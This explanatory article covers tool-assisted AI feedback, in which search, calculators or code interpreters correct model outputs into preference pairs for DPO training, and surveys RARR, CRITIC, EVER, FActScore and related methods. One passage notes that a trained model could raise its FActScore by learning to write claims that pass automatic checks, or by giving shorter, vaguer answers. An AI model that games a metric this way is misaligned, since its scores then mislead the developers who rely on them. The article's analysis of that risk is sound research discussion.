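# Tool-assisted AI feedback: correcting model outputs with external tools to make preference pairs

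## Preference pairs, AI feedback and the reason for adding tools

Tool-assisted AI feedback is a method of making training data for language models. An AI system checks an answer with an external tool, such as a search engine, calculator or code interpreter, corrects any errors it finds, and pairs the corrected answer with the original so that a model can learn from the difference. Suppose a developer asks a model for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and the draft gives his birthplace as Boston. A second model searches for his birthplace, finds an encyclopedia entry that gives it as Paris, and corrects that sentence without changing the rest. The developer now has two nearly identical answers to the same request, and anyone can check why the corrected one is better.

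A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the example, the corrected answer is chosen and the draft is rejected, so this is a rewritten pair. To produce it, a verifier reads the search result and decides whether the claim holds, and a reviser writes the corrected answer. One model can do both jobs.

The labels are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from feedback, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. The corrected biography, for example, may well contain a false date that nobody searched for.

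### How a model learns from pairs

Most training methods for preference pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The model supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ in a comparison depends only on the difference between their rewards:

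$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this probability. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and collecting more pairs would not show how good an answer is on an absolute scale.

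A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$, which nobody observes directly. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels probable, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then tunes the language model that produces the answers to maximise the estimated reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from its starting point.

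Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their starting observation is that the penalised objective has an exact solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, the best model $\pi^*$ multiplies that probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

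$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, however, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stay frozen as a copy of the starting model. Write $g_\theta$ for the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability:

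$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The loss on a single preference pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. A larger $\beta$ makes drift more costly.

At the first step the two models are the same, so both values of $g_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the Paris biography ten times as likely as it was and the Boston draft a tenth as likely, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting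 could cause the model to degenerate. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, making the draft less likely would reduce the loss even if the corrected answer became no more likely.

In the standard DPO recipe, both answers come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and are then labelled. Text sampled from the model being trained is on-policy, and text from anywhere else (another model, a person, an old dataset) is off-policy. People use "on-policy" a little loosely for preference data. According to Lambert, it covers answers from the current family of models, whereas in reinforcement learning it means data from the latest version of the model. Lambert also says that on-policy pairs matter a good deal for RLHF, but that the need for them is not well documented.

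In a rewritten pair, the draft is on-policy, but the corrected answer mixes the draft's words with the reviser's, and the reviser may be a different and larger model. Rafailov and colleagues describe a partial fix for pairs that come from an outside source and whose original model is unavailable. They first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ closer to the text it will score.

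### AI feedback and Constitutional AI

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that as of 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. AI feedback means using AI systems to produce such judgements of quality. The field began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. People instead supplied a short list of written principles and a few worked examples.

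Its supervised stage used critique and revision. The researchers gave a helpful but unguarded assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful content. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the assistant obliged. They then asked the same model to criticise its reply against a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and then rewrite it. The new version called the hack an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

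In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers, along with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

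In *Constitutional AI*, the supervised stage fine-tuned the model on the revisions and left the harmful first replies out of the data. The comparison stage used pairs of fresh samples, neither of which was a rewrite of the other. Tool-assisted feedback that rewrites outputs combines the two stages by pairing each revision, as the preferred response, with the original draft, as the rejected one. This explicitly trains the model away from its draft as well as towards the correction.

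Bai and colleagues also found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. Correcting factual errors probably depends more on accurate critiques. A critic can tell from the reply alone that it helps someone break into a network, but a false birthplace reads as well as the true one, so the critic has to know the answer already or look it up.

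### What a judge without tools misses

Statisticians have recently formalized this worry. Liu and colleagues' survey describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human would prefer one answer with an AI proxy, and focuses on how closely the proxy matches that probability and how its bias affects the model trained on it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats AI labels as biased observations of human preferences. It lists three known biases of AI judges, which favor longer answers, answers in first position, and answers from models similar to the judge. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not reduce such biases, and Xia and colleagues warn that mixing in a few human labels does not generally remove them either. Lambert gives a similar rule of thumb, that human preference data have high noise and low bias,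 while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias.

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose computing the loss on a small set of answers twice, once with human labels and once with AI labels. They reweight the difference to account for how the small set differs from the large AI-labelled set, then subtract it from the loss on the large set. This method still needs human labels, and it aims at human preference. That is the wrong target when the question is where someone was born, because the judgement of an annotator who does not look up the answer is also only a proxy for the truth.

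On factual questions, the bias comes mostly from the judge's memory. *Do Before You Judge*, a 2025 study of AI judges, found that they tend to be better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. Having the judge answer the question first, then use its answer as a reference, helped a lot with spotting wrong answers when its own answer was correct. When its own answer was confidently wrong, it graded against that error and could penalise correct answers. This evidence suggests that more deliberation helps a judge use the facts in its memory but does not correct errors there.

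A panel of judges helps less than one would hope, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors made on the medical benchmark HealthBench by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to language-model judges. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Grading against a rubric is quite different from checking a fact such as a birthplace, but there is no obvious reason for shared gaps in factual memory to be less common.

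A tool adds outside information. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared judges who had only a list of reference answers with judges who had retrieved facts, on questions where the reference lists were incomplete. The mean scores were 0.291 to 0.339 with only the lists and 0.645 to 0.780 with retrieved facts. In a wider set of 624 development answers, judging by the references wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, so a match with a reference usually meant that an answer was correct, but a mismatch did not reliably mean that it was wrong.

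Evidence only helps if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that language-model judges often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with their memory. The replacements were artificial, but a verifier faces much the same conflict when a search result contradicts its memory, which is exactly when the search is worth running.

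### Rewriting an answer or choosing between answers

A tool can help make a preference pair in two ways, rewriting and choosing. In rewriting, the tool finds an error and the reviser changes the text, as in the birthplace example. In choosing, the developer samples several answers and, without editing them, uses the tool to decide which to mark as chosen, which produces a ranked pair. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a system for choosing. The system gives an AI annotator web search and code execution, and falls back on an ordinary AI annotator when no tool looks useful.

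Choosing between sampled answers can keep both answers in the pair on-policy, but if every sampled biography says Boston, there is no right answer to choose. Rewriting can supply Paris, but the chosen answer then contains words that the model might hardly ever have produced.

### Atomic claims and FActScore

Both jobs require checking long answers, which are rarely entirely true or entirely false. The usual unit is the atomic claim, a single statement taken from a longer text so that a verifier can check it separately. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes a sampled biography in which one sentence describes Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris. Splitting that sentence lets a verifier accept the birthplace and reject the occupation.

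The standard measure built on this unit is FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Let $\mathcal{A}_y$ be the list of atomic claims in an answer $y$, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ their number, and $\mathcal{C}$ a reference source such as Wikipedia. The score of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a]$$

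where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not decline to answer. If a biography makes four claims and only the birthplace is wrong, it scores 0.75, and the correction brings it to 1.

The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. Their human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%, so search access alone still left more than a quarter of PerplexityAI's claims unsupported. These scores for 2023 systems are out of date, but the pattern of errors suggests where tools are likely to help. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% to 16% as the subjects became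 rarer, and claims late in an answer were wrong more often than early ones.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model labels each claim using retrieved passages. They reported an error rate below 2% in estimating a model's overall score. Developers can run such a scorer over thousands of drafts. The measure is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that also extracts claims and then validates them. The measure covers only precision, so deleting the wrong birthplace from the draft would raise the draft's score to 1, just as correcting it would.

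## Correcting factual claims with retrieval

Replacing "Boston" with "Paris" takes several steps, and the choices at each step affect the resulting preference pair. Researchers developed most of these steps between 2022 and 2024 to repair answers before users read them. Some then used the repaired answers as training data.

### From a draft to a stored pair

Suppose a model writes this short biography: "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist who was born in Boston in 1955. He learned his first piece in a single afternoon." Published systems would process this invented draft roughly as follows.

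1. Sample a draft. The developer asks the model for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma and keeps the answer exactly as it comes.
2. Split the draft into atomic claims. A language model turns the two sentences into four claims: Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, Yo-Yo Ma was born in Boston, Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955, and Yo-Yo Ma learned his first piece in a single afternoon. Every claim repeats the name, so that a verifier can check it without the rest of the text.
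3. Write queries. The model turns each claim into a question for a search engine, such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?"
4. Retrieve evidence. The search engine returns web pages, and a ranking model picks the passages that best match each question. Here they include an encyclopedia entry on a cellist born in Paris in 1955, but nothing about his first piece.
5. Give each claim a verdict. The verifier marks the occupation and the year as supported, Boston as contradicted, and the single afternoon as "not enough information".
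6. Rewrite. The reviser changes Boston to Paris. It has no evidence with which to correct the afternoon, so it deletes that sentence. Other systems would keep it or attach a warning.
7. Check again. The reviser may have introduced a new error, so the verifier repeats steps 2 to 5 on the new text. If a claim fails, the reviser tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
8. Store the pair. The corrected biography becomes the chosen answer and the draft becomes the rejected one. A draft that needed no changes produces no pair.

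These changes raise the biography's FActScore from 0.5 to 1.

Splitting a draft into claims can hide errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing links of time, cause and comparison, adds any context that the claim presupposes, and checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. The extraction prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) includes an instruction to copy claims exactly as stated, even if they look false. Without that instruction, a model might correct Boston to Paris in its list of claims. The verifier would then approve the corrected claim, and Boston would stay in the draft.

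The judge also needs a rule that separates contradicted claims from claims the evidence doesn't cover. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries generated from a language model's memory, allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 instead of the claimed 1850. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the count of false claims. In a correction pipeline, the same mistake would also force the reviser to replace a claim that may be true, without evidence for the replacement.

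### Correction at answer time: RARR, CRITIC and Re-Ex

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that researches and revises the finished output of any text generator. It used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, with only a few worked examples in each prompt. PaLM wrote questions about every aspect of the passage, and the researchers pooled three samples of these questions to improve coverage. For each question, the system fetched five pages from Google Search, split them into four-sentence windows and kept the most relevant one.

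RARR then ran an agreement check before editing the text. PaLM stated the answers implied by the passage and by the evidence, then compared them. RARR edited the passage only if the answers disagreed, and discarded edits that changed more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original. When Gao and colleagues removed the agreement check, the editor began changing claims that the evidence didn't contradict. In one case, the system found a general page about invasive species travelling in ballast water and rewrote a sentence about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef.

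The wording of the query also affected the search results. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, whereas the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina. A verifier that searches with the model's words is more likely to find pages that repeat the model's mistake.

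Gao and colleagues tested RARR on 150 PaLM answers to factual questions. Human raters could attribute 35.4% of the sentences to retrieved evidence before editing and 43.4% afterwards. EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, reached 48.3% with evidence from the same searches. However, EFEC preserved the intent of the original in only 16% of cases, often because it cut a whole passage to one sentence, while RARR preserved it in 90%. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of methods that work at answer time, Huang (2026) concludes from this comparison that evaluations should report newly supported claims and surviving content separately.

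A claim can also be false even when a source supports it. In Huang's example, a user asks who holds an office today, and the retrieved passage names the previous holder. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong. All the systems in this section have this limitation, because they correct a draft towards whatever the search returns.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added repeated rounds of correction and measured how much the tool contributed. They ask the model what is wrong with its answer, whether it is plausible and whether it is true. While writing the critique, the model can send queries to Google. The search tool opens the top page and returns at most 400 characters around the matching snippet. The model then uses the critique to write a new answer. It can correct its answer up to three times, stopping early if two consecutive corrections leave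 the answer unchanged.

On three sets of 500 questions, the procedure raised ChatGPT's average F1 score (word overlap with the reference answers) by 7.7 points over its initial answers. When Gou and colleagues removed the search tool and had the models generate the evidence themselves, the average gain fell to about 2.3 points for ChatGPT and to nothing for the older text-davinci-003, which had gained 5.6 points with search. So most of the benefit came from the outside information rather than from the model reconsidering its answer.

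CRITIC also changed some answers that were already right. When the researchers used the reference answers to restrict correction to wrong ones, ChatGPT's gain rose by 4.7 points to 12.4, because CRITIC no longer altered correct answers. In a training set, altering a correct answer could produce a pair whose chosen answer is worse than its rejected one.

*RE-EX* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds an explanation step between retrieving evidence and editing the answer. The model first breaks the answer into sub-questions in a single prompt and searches for each. It then reads all the results together, lists the factual errors with the correct information for each, and uses that list to revise the answer. RARR, by contrast, goes through the evidence one snippet at a time and may edit after each.

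The test used 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, in which human annotators had already labelled the facts, about 31 per biography. With GPT-3.5 as the reviser, Re-Ex corrected 52.2% of the false facts and RARR corrected 36.9%. Without the explanation step, Re-Ex corrected 25.4% using search results and 40.3% using evidence the model supplied itself. GPT-3.5 seems to have had trouble using raw search results. GPT-4 depended much less on the explanation, correcting 45.2% without it and 50.2% with it.

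Even the better versions left about half of the false facts uncorrected. The measure can also overstate the number of corrections because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it can count a false fact as corrected when the reviser has only deleted or negated it.

### EVER: checking each sentence before writing the next

Editing a finished text can leave it inconsistent. Gao and colleagues examined an answer which argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a page on cartoon characters with four fingers and corrected the number, but left the conclusion that one hand was enough. Later sentences often depend on earlier ones. If a biography wrongly begins in Boston and goes on to describe a Massachusetts childhood, correcting the city means the rest of the paragraph needs correcting too.

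*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) tries to stop such errors from compounding. The model writes one sentence, then checks and corrects it before starting the next, so the corrected sentence becomes part of the context for what follows. In the running example, the model would write the second sentence with "Paris" already in its context.

EVER checks the parts of a sentence that could be factually wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places, which the paper calls concepts. The model writes a yes/no question about each concept and answers the questions in parallel. It must state its reasoning before choosing True, False or Not Enough Information. The questions include the claimed fact ("Was Yo-Yo Ma born in Boston?"), so searches based on them probably run some of the risk that Gao and colleagues saw with the peaches.

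Kang and colleagues tested three versions. In the self-checked version, the model answers the questions from memory. In the search-checked version, it writes without retrieved documents but checks its text against evidence from Google. The third version uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model retrieves documents before writing, and then checks the text against search results.

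Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, had a FActScore of 36.8% on biographies of 183 people without help. Self-checking raised this to 46.7% and search-checking to 76.9%. Kang and colleagues' adaptation of RARR reached only 37.8% with the same model, but RARR was designed for PaLM and may have been too demanding for a model with 7 billion parameters. The adaptation also added little to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, which was 71.8% alone, 74.3% with RARR and 94.5% with search-checking.

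Plain RAG without correction scored 79.4% with the Llama model, better than the search-checked version, and 92.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly as good as the search-checked version. Adding correction to RAG raised these scores to 86.4% and 95.8%. Giving the model the documents beforehand thus prevented many of the errors that checking would otherwise have needed to catch.

The benefit of correcting each step separately is less clear. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, EVER found the exact answer 42.3% of the time and CRITIC 40.3%. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to EVER correcting each reasoning step, while CRITIC corrects the whole chain at once. But they took CRITIC's figure from the CRITIC paper, and the two papers describe different samples of 500 questions, so the two-point gap is weak evidence for their explanation.

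Repeated correction made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's FActScore was 94.5% after one round, 94.7% after two, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four.

### Claims that the evidence does not settle

FActScore counts a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or lacks the information to verify it. A reviser has to distinguish these cases, because the source provides a replacement only when it contradicts the claim.

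EVER handles contradicted and unverifiable claims differently. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it to match. If there isn't enough evidence, the model rewrites the whole sentence using what was retrieved and a note on what it could not verify, then checks the new sentence. If a claim still can't be verified, the system declines to answer a short question that has no other verified answer, but in a biography it keeps the sentence and marks it "not sure". A developer who turns these biographies into training data has to decide what to do with the marks, because leaving them in the chosen answers would train the model to produce them.

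RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no support. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation because some of those claims are fabrications. Others need no source, such as their example that video games require electricity. Search does badly on such statements because few people write them down.

Kang and colleagues had annotators examine 300 cases in which EVER had returned Not Enough Information. In 65%, the evidence did not address the claim. Another 15% required a further inference from relevant evidence, and 9% involved subjective claims, such as whether a footballer had left a lasting impact on the sport. In the remaining 11%, EVER was wrong because the evidence did support or contradict the claim. Claims marked unverifiable are therefore often ones the search failed to cover, and a rule that deletes them all will remove true statements along with invented ones.

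FActScore covers only precision, so it does not penalise such deletions. *FactCorrector* (2026), a recent work on correcting long answers, gives the usual way to account for missing content. Let $S(y)$ be the number of supported claims in answer $y$, and $K$ the number that a sufficiently full answer should contain. Recall is then

$$R_K(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right)$$

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Take $K = 4$ for the cellist. The draft has two supported claims out of four, so precision, recall and F1@4 are all 0.5. Deleting both faulty claims raises precision to 1 but leaves recall at 0.5, for an F1@4 of 0.67. Changing Boston to Paris and deleting only the afternoon brings recall to 0.75 and F1@4 to 0.86.

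### Training on the corrected biographies

Kang and colleagues also proposed using DPO to train a model on pairs of EVER's corrected answers and the originals. The trained model then writes without any search or correction.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 preference pairs and measured FActScore on the same 183 people as before. They compared three versions of EVER against FactTune, Tian and colleagues' method, which ranks sampled biographies without rewriting them, and against a baseline that used plain RAG biographies as the chosen answers.

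| Chosen biographies in the training pairs | FActScore of the trained model |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-7B-chat before this training) | 36.8% |
| Higher-scoring samples (FactTune) | 45.4% |
| Drafts corrected from the model's own memory | 47.3% |
| Written with retrieved documents, not corrected | 50.2% |
| Drafts corrected with search | 52.8% |
| Written with retrieved documents, then corrected with search | 53.9% |

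Every kind of pair helped a good deal. The search tool's value is clearest in the two rows where EVER corrected unaided drafts. There, using search results instead of the model's memory raised the score from 47.3% to 52.8%.

The evidence for correction itself is much weaker. Biographies that the model wrote with retrieved documents in its prompt, without a verifier or reviser, brought the score to 50.2%. Correction with search added 2.6 points when it started from unaided drafts and 3.7 when it started from drafts written with retrieval. Retrieval alone therefore achieved nearly four-fifths of the best method's improvement over the original model.

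Such margins are also small for a test on 183 people with one score per method. If the scores of individual biographies have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 2 points. The actual error should be somewhat smaller because all the methods were tested on the same people. Retrieval would probably still beat no retrieval in a rerun, but the 2.6-point difference could easily shrink or disappear.

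The pairs also differed from the method's definition because Kang and colleagues used 20 other biographies per person, sampled from the model without help, as rejected answers instead of the uncorrected originals. A chosen biography and a separate sample differ in length, order and choice of facts as well as in accuracy, so the pair doesn't isolate the birthplace as the error. The experiment shows that corrected text makes good chosen answers, but it didn't test what a model would learn from a draft paired with its own correction.

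Another problem is that EVER selects what goes into a chosen biography in much the same way as the automatic FActScore grades it, so a model could raise its score by learning to write claims that pass such checks. Kang and colleagues report only FActScore for the trained models, with no human ratings or count of facts per biography, so shorter or vaguer answers may account for part of the improvement.

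Training on search-corrected drafts also helped less than checking answers with search at answer time. Search-checking had raised the same Llama model's score from 36.8% to 76.9%, or about 40 points, while training raised it by 16. But the trained model needs no search engine and answers at its normal speed.

### Time per answer

Correcting drafts is slow. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kang and colleagues measured an average of 210.5 seconds per biography for RARR, 195.7 for EVER with self-checking, 141.8 for EVER with search-based checking, and 115.4 when the model also retrieved documents before writing. At 141.8 seconds each, correcting 10,000 drafts one after another would take about 16 days. Developers can run many corrections in parallel, but they still pay for every model call and search.

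Re-Ex is much faster than RARR. Kim and colleagues report that Re-Ex takes 12.5 seconds per biography with GPT-3.5 and 48.9 with GPT-4, compared with 106.9 and 257.9 for RARR. Most of the time difference probably comes from reading all the evidence at once. Times from different papers are not comparable, because RARR took half as long in Kim and colleagues' GPT-3.5 test as in Kang and colleagues' test.

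More recent work reduces the number of searches. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to do the whole verification. The model groups claims by the person or thing they concern and searches once per group, with at most eight searches per answer. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts without searching. This saves the most searches on well-known subjects, but a confident error, such as a wrong birthplace, would go unchecked.

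### Later systems for text and images

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, combined rewriting with ranking. They trained a verifier, FenCE, to give a verdict and a written critique for each claim, using documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. The generator samples several answers to a prompt, and FenCE checks each answer passage by passage. The generator corrects a false claim if the relevant fact appears to be within its existing knowledge, and otherwise deletes the claim. As in EVER, the revised passage becomes the context for the next.

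FenCE then scores all the originals and revisions by their share of factual claims. The researchers first fine-tune the generator on the $k$ highest-scoring answers, and then run DPO on pairs that set one of these against any answer with a lower score. With $N$ originals and $N$ revisions, this gives up to

$$\binom{2N}{2} - \binom{2N-k}{2}$$

pairs for each prompt, which is the number of all possible pairs minus those that contain no top answer. Five originals, five revisions and $k = 3$ would give 24. Some of these pairs match a draft with its own correction, and others match two answers that share little wording.

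Xie and colleagues report FActScore improvements of 16.86% for Llama2-7B-chat and 14.45% for Llama3-8B-chat, which beat earlier factuality training by 8.83% and 6.96%. After training, the model wrote less about unfamiliar people and more about famous ones. The method combines a better verifier, rewriting, deletion, ranking and an extra round of fine-tuning, so these totals don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

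Later work on text has used retrieval-corrected pairs less directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) builds its DPO pairs by choosing between sampled answers. *CheckRLM* (2026) corrects factual claims while a model reasons over retrieved documents, but it uses a small set of preference pairs to train the model that recognises and corrects them. Kang and colleagues' comparison with plain retrieval-written text appears to have no follow-up on a newer language model.

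Rewritten pairs are more common in work on image descriptions, where the image replaces the search result. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), GPT-4V receives the image, the model's description and a reference description. It rates how badly each sentence departs from the image and makes minimal changes to the wrong ones. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revised and reference descriptions before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues advise for pairs from an outside source. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses an object detector to sort the model's own sentences into chosen and rejected, without rewriting them.

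In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) rechecked 8,386 published preference pairs for image descriptions. Two AI judges assessed each pair against its image, checking whether the chosen description was clearly better grounded, kept the essential content and introduced no important new error. A pair failed only if both judges rejected it. The judges rejected 568 pairs (about 7%) when given only instructions and 1,254 (about 15%) when the prompt also included two worked examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model being trained, then tried to repair the failed descriptions. Another judge approved 244 repairs from the instructions-only run and 746 from the run with examples.

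The repairs made little visible difference to the trained model. Before training, 53.0% of the model's descriptions on one benchmark mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Ordinary DPO on the original pairs reduced this to 37.7%. The figure was 36.0% for the version with 244 repairs and 40.3% for the one with 746. Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the loss function in the two repaired versions and don't report repeated runs, so these differences can't be attributed to the repairs.

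All the trained models described slightly less of what was in the picture, with coverage on a second benchmark falling from 51.7% to about 50%. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, the three trained models with valid results all scored below the original model's F1 of 84.18.

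## Correcting arithmetic and code by running it

A calculator or code interpreter gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. A search engine may not, so Gou and colleagues stored their Google results to make CRITIC's experiments repeatable. Calculator results also take less interpretation, because a verifier only has to compare two numbers rather than judge whether a web page supports a claim. But these tools check only the calculation or program they receive, not whether it was the right one for the question.

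### A worked example with a calculator

Suppose a user asks how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24, and what they cost at $1.35 each. The draft multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398, then multiplies 398 by $1.35 and gets $537.30. The verifier copies both calculations from the draft and runs them on a calculator. The first result is 408, so that step is wrong. The second is 537.30, so that step passes, even though the price is wrong because it is based on 398 pens.

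If the reviser changes only the 398 in the first step to 408, the second step still calculates the price of 398 pens. Running the calculator again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the arithmetic in each line is now correct. The reviser therefore has to keep everything before the first wrong step, correct that step, and regenerate everything after it. The new second step multiplies 408 by $1.35 and gets $550.80.

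| Version of the answer | First step | Second step | Steps the calculator rejects | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 17 × 24 = 398 | 398 × 1.35 = 537.30 | First | Wrong |
| Only the first number corrected | 17 × 24 = 408 | 398 × 1.35 = 537.30 | None | Wrong |
| Regenerated from the first wrong step | 17 × 24 = 408 | 408 × 1.35 = 550.80 | None | Right |
| Draft with a set-up error | 17 + 24 = 41 | 41 × 1.35 = 55.35 | None | Wrong |

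The last row shows a different draft, which adds the numbers of boxes and pens instead of multiplying them. It gets 41 pens and $55.35, and both steps pass the calculator check. To catch this error, the verifier has to work out from the question which calculation is needed, so it again relies on its own reasoning.

The first wrong step also matters for training. Ordinary DPO on the first draft and its correction would make the whole draft less likely, including the correct multiplication of 398 by 1.35. Step-DPO, a 2024 method described in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), avoids this by comparing single steps. It uses the DPO loss, but $x$ includes the prompt and all the correct steps before the error, $y_w$ is a correct next step, and $y_l$ is the wrong one. For the pens, the error comes in the first step, so $x$ is just the prompt, $y_w$ is "17 × 24 = 408" and $y_l$ is "17 × 24 = 398". *Step-Controlled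 DPO* (2024) instead generates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a specified step. It improved on plain DPO for three models, but it creates errors rather than correcting them as tool-assisted rewriting would.

### CRITIC with a program interpreter

Extracting calculations from prose is awkward, so Gou and colleagues had the model answer each maths problem with a short Python program. An interpreter ran the program and returned either an error message or the final answer. The model used this output to criticise and rewrite its program over up to four rounds, one more than when it used search results to correct factual answers. In a comparison without the tool, the model criticised and rewrote its programs without seeing their output.

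The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems. GSM8k and SVAMP contain school word problems, and TabMWP contains questions about tables.

| Model and problem set | First program | Corrected without interpreter output | Corrected with interpreter output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8k | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
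| text-davinci-003, GSM8k | 70.1% | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6% | 84.9% | 87.6% |

(The paper also gives 71.2% for text-davinci-003's GSM8k result with the interpreter, without explaining the difference.)

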